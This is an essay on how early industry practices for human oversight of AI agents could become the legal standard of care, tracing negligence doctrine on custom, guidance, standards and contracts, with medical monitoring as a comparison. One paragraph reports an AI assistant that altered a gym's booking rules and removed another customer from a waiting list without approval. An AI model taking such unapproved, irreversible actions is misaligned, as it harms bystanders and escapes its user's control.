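# How early deployers' practices become the legal standard for human oversight of AI agents

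## What it means for a practice to become a legal standard

Human oversight of an AI system means the arrangements people use to watch, check, correct or stop it. Lawmakers increasingly require it, and after an accident a court may have to decide whether a company did enough. Legal texts rarely specify how much is enough. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the article as a "functional, relatively non-prescriptive standard", which leaves the arrangements open.

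Meanwhile, companies have deployed AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions, and have had to choose how to supervise them. When a judge, an official or a standards committee needs to decide what counts as adequate supervision, those choices are the closest thing to an answer. So a practice that one firm adopted because it was cheap can become the standard for the next firm.

### Agents, deployers and forms of oversight

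Experts have not agreed on what an AI agent is. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, acknowledges this in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) and lists features that agents commonly share: they plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets. In practice, an AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running code, sending messages or making payments, to reach a goal. An agent can work under partial human supervision, and Herbosch (2025) includes such systems in *Liability for AI Agents* because the law has to deal with them too. The deployer is the organisation that uses an agent in its own work, as distinct from the developer that built it.

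The tightest form of oversight is approval before each action. The agent stops, shows an approval prompt asking a person to allow its next step, and waits. Many firms relax this so that the agent asks only before important steps. IMDA's examples of such steps are writing to a database and making a payment. For an agent with more freedom, its examples are deleting a database and paying out more than a set amount.

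With monitoring, a person watches the agent and can pause it or take over, but the agent does not wait for permission. A person who approves actions is usually said to be "in the loop", and one who watches is "on the loop". The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, the Australian government's guidance for its own agencies, allows either. With alerts, software checks the agent's actions and calls a person only when something looks wrong, so the person sees only what the software can detect. Review afterwards means reading the logs once the work is over. It cannot stop a bad payment, though it may reveal a pattern of similar ones.

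All of this takes attention. IMDA accepts that continuous oversight of everything agents do "becomes impractical at scale", and warns of automation bias, people's tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without checking it enough.

### A refund agent and its clerk

In an invented example, an online retailer of household goods uses an AI agent to handle customer complaints. The agent reads each complaint, looks up the order, issues a refund and edits the customer's record. Before each refund or edit, it shows a clerk an approval prompt with a one-line summary and two buttons. The clerk gets 500 prompts a day, spends about four seconds on each (a little over half an hour in all), and almost never presses "refuse".

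A customer returns an electric heater that the manufacturer has recalled as a fire risk. The agent refunds her, then marks the heater as returned in the record of a different customer with the same surname. The clerk approves the edit, which removes the second customer from the list for recall warnings. He keeps using his heater, and it starts a fire that destroys his kitchen.

Smaller accidents of this kind already happen. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that in August 2026, an AI assistant in Australia altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had approved neither action, and the assistant could not undo the removal.

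### Why breach is the element that matters

Negligence law makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. If the man with the burnt kitchen sues the retailer for negligence, he has to prove that the retailer owed him a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused him damage.

He should have little trouble establishing a duty of care. Herbosch explains that a deployer owes no separate duty merely because it uses AI. The duty comes from its relationship to the victim, and there is also a general duty to take reasonable care where others might suffer physical harm. Damage is clear because a fire destroyed his property. If the agent had only sent his $300 refund to a stranger, a negligence claim would have been harder, since negligence law sometimes limits recovery for purely financial loss. In that case, he would do better to sue the shop for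 breach of contract.

The clerk's haste may not have caused the harm. If the prompt showed only "update record: item returned", even an attentive clerk would have approved it, so the four seconds made no difference and the fault would lie in how the retailer designed the prompt. In *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, Whittaker (2026) summarises a legal statement on AI harms under English law that he helped to prepare as one of its expert advisers. Nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because it is not a legal person, but an employer can be liable for an employee who uses one carelessly. The claimant can therefore rely on the clerk's carelessness, for which the retailer is liable, or challenge the routine itself by objecting to the retailer's decision to put 500 such prompts a day in front of one person.

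To decide whether the retailer breached its duty, the court compares what it did with the standard of care, the level of care that a reasonable retailer would have shown. The reasonable retailer is hypothetical, so the lawyers present evidence of what other retailers actually do.

### Floors and ceilings

A practice is a floor if doing less counts as a fault, and a ceiling if doing that much is enough. Safety statutes are typical floors. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), an influential summary of American case law, anyone who breaks such a statute without excuse is negligent, provided that the statute aims to prevent that type of accident and to protect people like the victim. Obeying the statute does not automatically clear a defendant.

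Ceilings are rarer, and legislatures usually have to create them. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, give the example of a Michigan statute that treats the maker of a federally approved drug, with some exceptions, as having taken due care. Lawyers use the term "safe harbour" for a rule that protects a defendant who followed a named standard or practice.

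If approval by a clerk is only a floor, a competitor that lets its agent run unattended falls below the standard, and the retailer still has to defend its clerk's four-second approval. If it is a ceiling, the retailer wins by producing the log of the clerk's click.

A badly drawn floor can preserve weak oversight, just as a ceiling can. If a rule required a person to approve every edit to a customer record, a retailer would break it by replacing the approval prompts with a technical block that kept the agent from touching recall records. Yet that block would probably have prevented the damage to the kitchen.

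### Four routes from practice to law

The oldest route is custom, meaning what most firms or practitioners in a trade ordinarily do. A witness who knows the trade describes the custom, and the jury (or the judge, where there is no jury) decides how much weight to give that evidence. *Medical Malpractice and Proof of Negligence*, an H2O law-school casebook, quotes the Restatement's rule that following custom is evidence of care but "does not preclude a finding of negligence". Under New Mexico's standard jury instruction, published by NMOneSource, such evidence is likewise "not conclusive". American courts have roughly followed this rule since *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 decision about tugboats without radios. Medicine is the major exception, since professional custom ordinarily sets the standard there.

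In the kitchen case, the retailer's witness would testify that everybody uses one clerk and an approve button. The claimant could respond with evidence that some retailers do more. If the retailer's own manual told clerks to open the record before approving, he could use that as well, since courts also treat internal policies as relevant evidence.

Hurwitz and Lu looked at 107 reported American cases in which industry standards mattered, and concluded that following a standard almost never settles a case and that departing from one rarely does so alone. They found the cases through keyword searches, and ChatGPT wrote the first draft of the survey from their notes, so the survey is better evidence of which arguments recur than of how often they win. They also argue that custom deserves respect because it reflects a trade's experience, and that a custom only a year or two old reflects very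 little. That seems right, and it should weaken the retailer's witness, although it leaves a jury with little else to compare the retailer against.

The second route is guidance, which is a public body's advice on how to meet a duty and is not binding in itself. The agency decides what to include, but it often has to ask companies what they do. IMDA says it worked with government agencies and leading companies to collect current best practices, and the May 2026 version incorporated feedback from more than 60 companies. Our retailer might submit its approval prompt as a case study, and its lawyer might later cite the published version in court.

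The agency can also improve on the practices it hears about. The same framework advises firms to track how often people override the agent and how fast they respond, and the clerk would do very badly on both measures. The claimant can cite *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, which six agencies from five countries released together on 1 May 2026, according to CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency. Cybersecurity Dive quotes its call for human approval of actions "where the cost of error is high", such as deleting critical records. The two sides could dispute whether falsely marking a recalled heater "returned" counts as such an action.

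Advice can carry weight without coming from a public body. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, wrote the English statement that Whittaker summarises. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the statement includes failure to supervise or verify an AI system's output among the ways a professional can be negligent. The statement isn't binding, but the law firm Mills & Reeve expects it to "help to shape judicial thinking".

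The third route is through a technical standard, a document from a standards body that specifies how to do something. A committee writes it, traditionally by consensus and with some balance between interests, and firms may ignore it until a contract or a law refers to it. The AI Act gives strong legal effect to harmonised standards, which are those the European Commission has requested and cited in the EU's Official Journal. A firm that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A firm may comply in some other way, but then it has to demonstrate that it meets those requirements.

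That presumption concerns the AI Act and does not decide a negligence claim. Some American statutes do link compliance with a standard to liability. In *Toyota v. Reavis*, a 2021 Texas case that Hurwitz and Lu discuss, the carmaker benefited from a statutory presumption because it had met federal safety standards, and the court let the claimant respond with evidence that a standard was inadequate to protect the public.

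The clerk's routine would become a standard this way if the retailer's compliance manager sat on the committee and described the prompt, and the committee then put "confirmation by a natural person" in the text. The European rule would probably never apply to an agent that only handles refunds, because the Act does not list refunds as a high-risk use. It does list creditworthiness, so the rule could apply if the retailer also lets the agent decide who may buy on credit. Even then, the main obligations for high-risk systems do not start until 2 December 2027, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), an analysis of how oversight duties and contracts interact.

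Until that date, the same paper argues, contracts settle whether the human fallback is real, if anything does. Contracts and insurance terms are the fourth route. The parties set these terms, which bind only them. Suppose the retailer's payment company requires human approval of every refund, and its insurer's application form asks whether a person approves the agent's actions. The retailer truthfully answers yes. If either company later sues the retailer, the judge will start from the wording, and on a literal reading a four-second click is an approval. The man with the burnt kitchen never signed anything, so the clause cannot limit his claim, though his lawyer may cite it to show what firms in the trade expected of one another.

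### The two questions

These routes can reinforce one another. For example, an agency might publish a company's case study, a committee might borrow the agency's wording, and an insurer might copy the committee's clause into its form. An expert witness could then truthfully say that the whole trade follows the practice. Theories of path dependence, in which outcomes depend on the order of early events as well as on the merits of the options, give some reason to expect the first practice to last through these steps. But at almost every stage, a jury, agency, committee member or underwriter has the power to refuse it. Does early practice set the legal standard, or do courts and regulators override it when it matters?

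The other question is whether early practice would set a weak standard of oversight. This is separate from whether the practice would bind the courts, since even a good routine could become binding, and a poor one could be rejected in its first serious case. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that policymakers, developers and deployers have all made human oversight a priority, but that people rarely ask whether effective oversight is possible in a given system. A randomised study by Wang and colleagues, cited in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, gives some reason to ask. In it, 40 clinicians looked for knee-ligament tears on MRI scans, and 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance were attributable to automation bias. Reading medical images is not much like clearing 500 prompts a day, so the figure should not be applied to the clerk. Measured approval rates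 for real agents are more relevant evidence.

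## Industry custom in negligence law, 1884 to 1982

American courts now treat following a trade's custom as only evidence of care, but in the late nineteenth century they disagreed. Maine's highest court barred defendants from telling the jury what their trade ordinarily did, while Pennsylvania's held that a defendant who followed the ordinary practice was not negligent.

### A mine in Maine and a railway in Pennsylvania

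The Maine case began in December 1881, in a mine where a contractor named Mayhew was breaking rock at a fixed price per foot. He reached his tunnel from a platform 270 feet down the shaft. On the superintendent's orders, a miner cut a new ladder-hole, about three feet by two, in the platform. Nobody put a rail or a light beside it or told Mayhew, who fell 35 feet through it.

In *Mayhew v. Sullivan Mining Co.* (1884), the trial judge refused to let the company ask a miner with 25 years' experience whether he had ever seen a railing round a ladder-hole underground. The appeal judges agreed. One of them, Barrows, wrote that even if every mine had left such holes unguarded "since the days of Tubal-Cain" (a metalworker in Genesis), that would not tend to show ordinary prudence. He defined ordinary care as the care that prudent people take, and thought "custom" and "average" had no place in the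 definition.

Barrows also had a narrower reason, which was that the company's questions were about railings in general, while Mayhew was complaining about a hole that someone had cut, without warning, in a platform he used every day. Barrows doubted that the company could find another mine that had done that. Any argument from custom has this problem, because a defendant can usually describe its conduct so broadly that everyone else seems to do the same. The retailer with the refund agent would say that clerks throughout the trade approve what agents do, but it might struggle to find another firm that gives one clerk 500 prompts a day.

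The Pennsylvania case came six years later. A narrow-gauge railway regularly carried standard-gauge car bodies on its own, narrower trucks (the frames that hold the wheels). Where the parts did not fit, workers filled the gap with hardwood blocks tied on with telegraph wire. A brakeman died in an accident involving one of these cars, and a jury found the railway liable.

Writing for the state's Supreme Court in *Titus v. Bradford* (1890), Mitchell overturned the verdict. The dead brakeman's own witnesses had testified that the railway often carried cars this way, and at least two other narrow-gauge lines did the same. Mitchell called the ordinary usage of the business "the unbending test of negligence" and held that no jury could find a usual method negligent merely because a safer one existed. Otherwise, he feared, juries would "dictate the customs or control the business of the community".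 He also found that the brakeman had known the risk and accepted it, so under the law of the time the railway would have won even without the rule about custom.

Mitchell later explained, in *Cunningham v. Fort Pitt Bridge Works* (1901), that although a defendant could disprove negligence by showing that its method was usual, a claimant could not prove negligence just by showing that a method was unusual. Workmen had been sliding iron beams of nearly a ton each along a pair of skids by hand when at least one toppled and killed a labourer. His widow offered evidence that the trade normally used a crane. Mitchell held that a claimant also had to show that the unusual method was more dangerous than the ordinary one. Otherwise, he pointed out, a claimant could prove a firm negligent just by showing that it had bought the newest and best machine before its rivals did.

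Pennsylvania law therefore did not require more care than was customary, and departing from custom was not negligence by itself. This protected firms that followed a poor custom, but it had the advantage of leaving firms free to adopt a better practice.

Both courts kept to their positions for a while. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania applied *Titus* to another workplace death in 1891, and Maine's court repeated the *Mayhew* rule in 1897 in *Sawyer v. J. M. Arnold*, a case about defective machinery. The view that eventually prevailed lay between the two. Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the United States Supreme Court in *Texas & Pacific Railway v. Behymer* (1903) that "what usually is done may be evidence of what ought to be done", but that reasonable prudence determines what ought to be done, whether or not people usually do it.

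In *St. Louis & San Francisco Railroad Company v. Keathley* (1916), a locomotive fireman hurt himself when his shovel struck a hole in the floor of the tender. The trial judge excluded evidence that other railways' tenders had the same hole in the same place. The Arkansas Supreme Court held that the jury should have heard this evidence and decided how much weight to give it.

### *The T.J. Hooper*

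The most famous statement of the modern rule comes from a case about tugboats. On 7 March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* left Hampton Roads, Virginia, each towing three barges of coal. Around midnight on 8 March, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, the only refuge before New York. The next day a gale caught them near Atlantic City. The last barge in each tow leaked, and its pumps failed. Both crews got off safely before the barges sank. The owners of the coal and the barges sued, and the tugs' owner asked the court to clear it of fault.

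Four other tugs with three loaded barges had set out the same afternoon, and all four had sheltered at the breakwater. Three of their captains testified that they had heard weather forecasts by radio. The government station at Arlington broadcast twice a day. On 8 March, its morning forecast predicted increasing easterly winds, and its evening forecast predicted "fresh to strong" winds. The captains of the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* heard neither forecast. Each had his own radio, but the *Hooper* captain's was generally out of order and the *Montrose* captain's was a home-made set that worked badly. Both admitted that they would probably have taken shelter had they heard the forecasts.

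In *New England Coal & Coke Co. v. Northern Barge Corp.* (1931), the trial judge, Coxe, thought the captains had no obligation to stop based on the sky or the barometer, so the tugs' owner was negligent only if the tugs had a duty to carry working radios. No statute imposed that duty on the tugs, since the radio law covered only steamers carrying fifty or more people.

Coxe found the duty in what other tugs did. One of the owner's own witnesses, the captain of the *Menominee*, put the share of coastwise tugs with radios at 90 per cent, and Coxe concluded that their use amounted "almost to a universal practice". The figure was one captain's estimate and not a count. Many of the sets belonged to the captains personally, which Coxe acknowledged but did not think important. (He was not quite consistent about it: he reported testimony that the *Menominee*'s owner had supplied its radio, then listed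 that radio among the captains' own.)

On appeal in *The T.J. Hooper*, Learned Hand (1932) agreed with the result but described the trade very differently. He did not think coastwise carriers had a general custom of equipping their tugs with radios, since only one line did so and the others left radios to their crews. He therefore had to consider whether the owner could use the lack of a general custom as a defense.

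In The T.J. Hooper (1932), Judge Learned Hand held that custom among tug owners could not excuse the lack of a working radio. He wrote that reasonable prudence is usually the same as common prudence, but that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Courts must therefore make the final decision, because some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". A suitable radio was cheap, and reliable if maintained. A tug towing half a mile of heavy barges had little power to manoeuvre and no other way to learn of approaching storms.

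His best-known sentences are about an entire trade that is careless, but he then added that the case did not raise that problem. There was "no custom at all" because some tugs had radios and others did not, so a court could side with the owners who had thought them necessary.

In *The Path to the T. J. Hooper* (1992), Richard Epstein, a law professor who defends custom, centred his criticism on this mismatch between the facts of the case and its famous rule. The trial opinion supports him. If nine tugs in ten carried radios, the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* fell below the custom of their trade, and a court that deferred completely to custom could still have found against them. A case in which custom and prudence required the same thing is weak evidence that courts need the power to overrule custom.

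Hand can be defended if the relevant custom is the owners' practice rather than the crews'. Coxe counted radios on tugs, while Hand counted owners who supplied them. Nearly all owners, including the *Hooper*'s, left radios to their captains. If that was the custom, the *Hooper*'s owner followed it and still lost, so Hand's rule did affect the outcome. The same ambiguity about whose practice counts could arise with AI agents if most employees checked an agent's work on their own initiative but few employers arranged for them to do so.

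Later accounts tend to omit these details. Hurwitz and Lu, for example, describe the industry's custom as going without radios, though neither judge found this. Even so, 89 different courts have cited the opinion a total of 381 times, according to the case-law database Go Syfert. Not all of them used it to criticize an industry. In *Sullivan v. Vernay Products* (1996), a federal appeals court cited it for the point that judges need a good reason before finding that a whole trade has lagged.

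### The Carroll Towing formula

If custom doesn't decide what care requires, courts need another test. Fifteen years after the tugboat case, Hand proposed one in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a missing human attendant. A barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor after a tug's crew had adjusted its mooring lines. It drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge, and it sank with its cargo of flour. The bargee, who was responsible for looking after the barge, had been ashore for 21 hours. If he had been on board, he could have called for help in time to save it.

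Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three quantities: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the loss if it did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden is less than the probability multiplied by the loss:

B < P × L

With tugs constantly moving barges in and out on a busy wartime afternoon, Hand thought it fair to require a bargee on board during working hours. He left open whether one had to be there at night, when the custom might be different. If it was, even he thought that perhaps custom should control.

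Suppose, with invented numbers, that the retailer's refund agent would cause an average of $5,000 of harm a month if nobody checked its work. In most months the harm would be small losses from misdirected refunds, but very occasionally it would include a fire. Human review costs $2,400 a month, including wages, software and the delay to honest customers.

The useful comparison is between the cost of a precaution and the part of the expected loss that it removes. Comparing the $2,400 cost of review with the full $5,000 expected loss would be right only if review prevented every error. If review catches 80 per cent of the errors, and these are as harmful on average as the rest, it saves $4,000, and under the formula the retailer is negligent without it. If it catches 15 per cent, it saves only $750, and the retailer is not negligent for omitting it. The saving equals the cost when review catches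 48 per cent of the errors.

If every retailer uses the review that catches 15 per cent, a firm that drops it adds $750 a month of expected harm and saves $2,400, so by the formula dropping it is not in itself negligent. But keeping it does not prove reasonable care, because $4,250 of expected harm remains and there may be a cheap way to reduce it. The same clerk might catch 80 per cent in the same hours by properly examining the few edits that could hurt somebody. Or a technical block on recall records might cost $500 a month and prevent $1,500 of harm. Either would pass the test, and a retailer that ignored both could be negligent even if it did what its competitors do.

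A jury can treat the custom of review as some evidence of the burden, because it suggests that firms can afford to spend $2,400 a month on oversight. The custom shows very little about how many errors the clerks catch unless somebody in the trade has measured it. A witness who truthfully testifies that "everyone has a person approve these" has left out the number of errors caught, which the whole calculation depends on.

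Real cases rarely supply such numbers. Hand had conceded in *Conway v. O'Brien* (1940) that nobody can estimate these quantities in practice, and juries do not usually work through the algebra. The formula is still useful for showing what a claimant has to argue, which is that a particular precaution would have prevented more harm than it cost.

### *Trimarco v. Klein* and the Restatement

In the tugboat case, the defendant tried to use custom as a defense. Claimants can also use it to help prove negligence, as a New York tenant named Trimarco did after his glass bathtub door shattered in 1976 and cut him badly. The door was ordinary glass, but it looked just like tempered safety glass, which he and his wife had assumed it was. He won a $240,000 judgment at trial, according to *Use of Custom*, a Lumen Learning teaching text on the case.

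In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), according to Open Casebook's *Supplemental Chapters*, the plaintiff offered evidence that shatterproof materials had been in common use for bathroom enclosures since at least the early 1950s. Safety organisations and federal publications had also warned about plain glass. An intermediate court dismissed the case, but New York's highest court held that a jury could find the landlord negligent on this evidence. The judges explained that a custom does not have to be universal to count, as long as it is well enough defined in the same line of business that the defendant knew or should have known of it. The jury must still decide whether the custom itself is reasonable.

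Trimarco did not keep his $240,000 award, however. The court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had let the jury see a 1972 statute on safety glass that applied only to later installations. The landlord had not broken the statute, but it could still be found negligent for not keeping up with other landlords' practices.

Section 13 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* states these results as two rules. The first is the familiar rule about following custom. Under the second, a departure from custom is evidence of negligence only if it increases risk, and this evidence also does not settle the case. The risk condition resembles Mitchell's point about the beams. A retailer that replaced its clerk with a more effective technical block would depart from custom but make customers safer, so the departure should not count against it.

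The official comment extends custom to include standards published by private organisations and recommendations from government agencies. In an ordinary negligence case, a committee's document on human oversight is therefore evidence of custom in much the same way as testimony about what tug owners did in 1928.

Section 16 deals with statutes, and complying with one is also not a complete defence. The radio law did not apply to the *Hooper*, but its owner was still held liable. However, nobody is negligent for omitting a precaution that a statute forbids, whereas Section 13 gives no such protection to someone who follows a bad custom. So if a law required a clerk to approve every edit, the man with the burnt kitchen could not claim that the retailer was negligent for keeping the clerk, though he could still argue that it should also have added a technical block.

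### Should courts defer to custom?

*Tort Law* (2016), a Cambridge University Press textbook, says that one court "famously held" that following custom defeats any claim of negligence, but that later cases have not uniformly supported so strong a rule. Scholars still disagree about whether that is a good thing. Hemel (2016), in *Tort Law as a Public Good*, writes that two of the most important influences on the economics of accident law disagree on this question.

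One argument for deferring to custom is that firms know their business better than jurors do. A retailer, for example, knows what its clerks cost and how many customers it loses when refunds are slow. Jurors learn about the business in a few days from paid experts, after an accident that looks easy to prevent in hindsight. They may therefore underestimate B, the burden of taking precautions. Solomon's article on the power of juries in tort law draws on psychology to question whether jurors identify social norms as well as lawyers assume. He argues that courts should defer to custom, statutes and the market by default, though a party could probably rebut that presumption.

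Predictability is another advantage. Before an accident, a firm can find out what its competitors do, but it can only guess what a jury will think afterwards. This is useful to insurers as well as defendants.

The case for deferring to custom is strongest where the people at risk are also the paying customers. Coal shippers and barge owners hired tugs repeatedly, so if a radio saved them more than it cost, they had good reason to demand tugs that carried one. A custom that emerges from such bargaining may already satisfy the Carroll Towing formula better than a court could. In *Some Reflections on Custom in the IP Universe*, a later response to a critic of custom, Epstein writes that he still defends custom in "a wide range" of tort and contract settings.

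But many victims never bargained with anyone. If the fire in the kitchen spreads next door, the neighbour has no contract with the retailer and no say in how its trade supervises agents. Retailers pay for better review, but the neighbour is harmed when review is poor, so the customary level can suit them and not him. Even a contract may not help. Trimarco had a lease, but he could not tell one kind of glass from the other, so he could hardly have negotiated for the safer one. The heater's owner is a customer, but he is even less likely to discover that a clerk spends four seconds on each edit.

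Deference to custom may also discourage improvement. *Torts and Innovation* (Parchomovsky and Stein, 2008) argues that relying on custom puts innovators at a disadvantage and favours firms that copy conventional technology. A firm that copies can defend its method by showing that others use it, while an innovator has to persuade a jury that its unfamiliar method is safe. The condition in Section 13 about increased risk should reduce this effect, but a cautious lawyer might still advise the retailer to keep the clerk.

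Litigation also produces information, which is Hemel's subject. If proof of custom ended cases early, a retailer might never have to reveal that its clerk caught 15 per cent of errors, and its competitors and customers would not find out.

For AI agents, the arguments against deferring to industry custom look stronger at first, because the custom is new and most of the people it endangers cannot see it. The argument for deferring to the industry's expertise is harder to dismiss, and it has succeeded most in medicine.

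## Two medical monitoring practices that became the standard of care, 1957 to 2026

Doctors have come closer than any other group to setting their own legal standard, so medicine is a good place to see what happens when the law follows what practitioners already do. Two of the practices that became standard in medicine are forms of monitoring, and both are still in place. American maternity wards began recording babies' heartbeats continuously during labour in the 1970s, and in 1986 American anaesthetists adopted a written list of what to watch while a patient is unconscious.

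### How far doctors set their own standard

According to Peters (2024), in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, the ordinary rule about custom also applied to American doctors at the start of the twentieth century, and the exception grew along with their social status. Its defenders argued that lay jurors should not be able to condemn a method that most doctors use, and that doctors, unlike railways and merchants, would put other people's safety ahead of profit. Under a strict version of the exception, it doesn't matter whether a treatment works. In 2017 Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld a decision that customary care "need not be scientifically tested or proven effective".

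English law adopted a slightly different test in *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). A patient had suffered fractures when the hospital gave him electroconvulsive therapy without a muscle relaxant. Doctors disagreed about whether to use one. The judge, McNair, told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he acts as a responsible body of other doctors would. The test protects him even if that body is a minority.

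In *Helling v. Carey* (Hunter, 1974), by contrast, Washington State's Supreme Court held doctors negligent as a matter of law even though they had followed their profession's usual practice. Their patient, Barbara Helling, had glaucoma, in which rising pressure inside the eye damages the optic nerve. By the time they diagnosed it, she was 32 and had lost nearly all her peripheral vision. A pressure test would have found the disease earlier, but eye specialists did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them has it. The doctors had won in both lower courts, but the Supreme Court reversed and ordered a new trial on damages alone.

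Under the Carroll Towing formula, this was harder than it looks because the cost of finding a case depends on how often doctors repeat the test. If each test cost $5, an invented price, doctors would spend $125,000 to find one case, which seems a fair price for a young woman's sight. If each patient needed ten tests before turning 40, the price would be $1.25 million. Eye specialists would know how often to repeat the test, but judges wouldn't. In his separate opinion in *Helling v. Carey*, Utter agreed with the result because the test was simple, harmless and definitive, but he was uneasy about attaching "a stigma of moral blame" to doctors who had taken every precaution their profession prescribed.

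In 1997 the House of Lords claimed a more modest power. Lord Browne-Wilkinson held in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* that a judge may reject a body of medical opinion that does not stand up to logic, though he expected this to happen rarely. Patrick Bolitho, aged two, was in hospital in London with croup and had two episodes of laboured breathing. A nurse called a doctor, who did not come, and Patrick later suffered cardiac arrest and severe brain damage. Specialists disagreed about whether a competent doctor would have put in a breathing tube. The Lords found the defence experts' view logical. Timms Law's *Clinical Negligence* recounts that the defence won at all three levels. As in *The T.J. Hooper*, the court announced a power to overrule an entire trade or profession in a case where it did not need to use it.

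The American Law Institute's members approved a restatement of medical malpractice law in May 2024. Section 5 requires the care "regarded as competent among similar medical providers in the same or similar circumstances". Jurors still cannot apply their own view of good medicine, but a claimant can now call doctors to testify that a common practice is obsolete. If the jurors believe them, the defendant's compliance with custom is no defense.

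This change had precedents in American law. By 2000, Peters counts, twelve American jurisdictions had expressly rejected reliance on custom and nine more had endorsed a "reasonable physician" standard. He also reports that an early draft treated custom as presumptively the standard. The drafters removed that presumption after claimants' lawyers objected, but kept a comment that prevailing practices are "usually" competent. Peters advised the drafters and likes the result, so he is not a neutral source. Aaron, Robertson and King (2025), in *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, expect many courts to keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now.

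Section 6 of the restatement gives extra weight to official guidelines, but mainly when the doctor relies on them. *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively* (Hall, 2026) illustrates this with breast screening. A doctor who followed a federal task force's advice to screen low-risk women every two years could put the case to a jury on that guideline alone, without an expert. A patient could not prove negligence just by showing that the American Cancer Society recommends yearly screening. Stewart and Peck, two lawyers who represent claimants, call this unfair. Hall, who helped write the section, replies that medicine often has more than one reasonable approach, so following an authoritative guideline is good evidence of care, but departing from one is only weak evidence of negligence. This reasoning respects minority practice as *Bolam* does, but less strongly.

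### Electronic fetal monitoring

A baby can run short of oxygen during labour, and changes in its heart rate can indirectly signal this. A nurse or midwife can listen to the heartbeat at intervals with a trumpet-shaped stethoscope or a hand-held ultrasound device. American nursing and midwifery bodies recommend doing so every 15 to 30 minutes in the active part of the first stage of labour, and every 5 to 15 minutes in the second stage. Alternatively, a machine can continuously record the heart rate and contractions as a line graph. If the graph suggests a problem, staff can deliver the baby early, often by caesarean.

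Inventors developed continuous fetal heart rate monitoring in the 1960s and hospitals widely adopted it in the 1970s, according to *A study of an intelligent system to support decision making*, the protocol for a British trial. They hoped it would reduce deaths and cerebral palsy. Most of the evidence on whether it worked came later. *Intermittent Auscultation for Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Surveillance* reports that the randomised trials took place after continuous monitoring had become the standard of care.

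Cochrane's *Continuous cardiotocography (CTG) as a form of electronic fetal monitoring (EFM)* pools 13 trials with more than 37,000 women. Twelve of the trials compared continuous monitoring with listening to the fetal heart at intervals. In the results below, a risk ratio under 1 means the outcome was less common with continuous monitoring, and a range that includes 1 means chance could explain the difference.

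| Outcome | Risk ratio (95% range) | Trials | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizures in the newborn | 0.50 (0.31 to 0.80) | 9 | 32,386 |
| Death around the time of birth | 0.86 (0.59 to 1.23) | 11 | 33,513 |
| Cerebral palsy | 1.75 (0.84 to 3.63) | 2 | 13,252 |
| Caesarean delivery | 1.63 (1.29 to 2.07) | 11 | 18,861 |
| Forceps or vacuum delivery | 1.15 (1.01 to 1.33) | 10 | 18,615 |

Monitoring halved seizures, which are rare (about one in 500 births), and raised the caesarean rate by more than half. It made no clear difference to cerebral palsy, the harm it was supposed to prevent, but that estimate is so imprecise that the trials are compatible with either a small benefit or a serious harm. *Continuous Electronic Fetal Monitoring during Labor*, a polemic against the practice, estimates that hospitals must monitor 667 women to prevent one seizure, and that 15 of those women would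 have caesareans.

Some evidence also supports continuous monitoring. The British protocol cites a pooled analysis in which monitoring cut the odds of death from oxygen shortage during labour by 58 per cent, with a range from 2 to 83 per cent. In national records of 1.7 million births, babies whose mothers had monitoring were less likely to die early, although the two groups of mothers may have differed in other ways. So continuous monitoring probably helps some babies, but the case for using it on everyone is weak. *Intrapartum Fetal Monitoring*, a review for family doctors, recommends structured listening as an option in low-risk labour, yet describes continuous monitoring as standard practice.

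American hospitals used electronic fetal monitoring on a growing share of pregnant women. AAFP's *ACOG Recommendations for Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* puts the share at 62 per cent in 1988, 74 per cent in 1992 and 85 per cent in 2002. *Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* (2025), the guideline of the American obstetricians' college (ACOG), puts it at nearly 90 per cent. The largest trial, with almost 13,000 women, dates from 1985, so most of this rise came after the disappointing results.

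The usual explanation is defensive medicine, meaning care that doctors give mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. If a baby has brain damage and the doctor only listened at intervals, the family's lawyer can say that nine doctors in ten would have used the machine. Under a custom-based standard, that is close to a winning argument, whatever the trials found. The timing also fits, since malpractice suits surged in the mid-1970s, just as the machines were spreading. Doctors at university hospitals have told Peters that it was safer to "stay in the pack" with discredited practices than to leave it.

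This evidence doesn't show how much of the spread lawsuits caused. The doctors' remarks to Peters were about medicine in general, and two trends in the same decade may have little to do with each other. Hospitals also have other reasons to keep the machines, since they produce a written record and listening at intervals requires enough nurses. In Britain, where patients can also sue, the protocol estimated that about 60 per cent of women in labour met the official criteria for continuous monitoring. NICE, which issues clinical guidelines for the health service, sets those criteria and ties the level of monitoring to a risk assessment. That suggests guidance can limit a practice, though the 60 per cent is the share of women who qualify, and the share actually monitored may differ.

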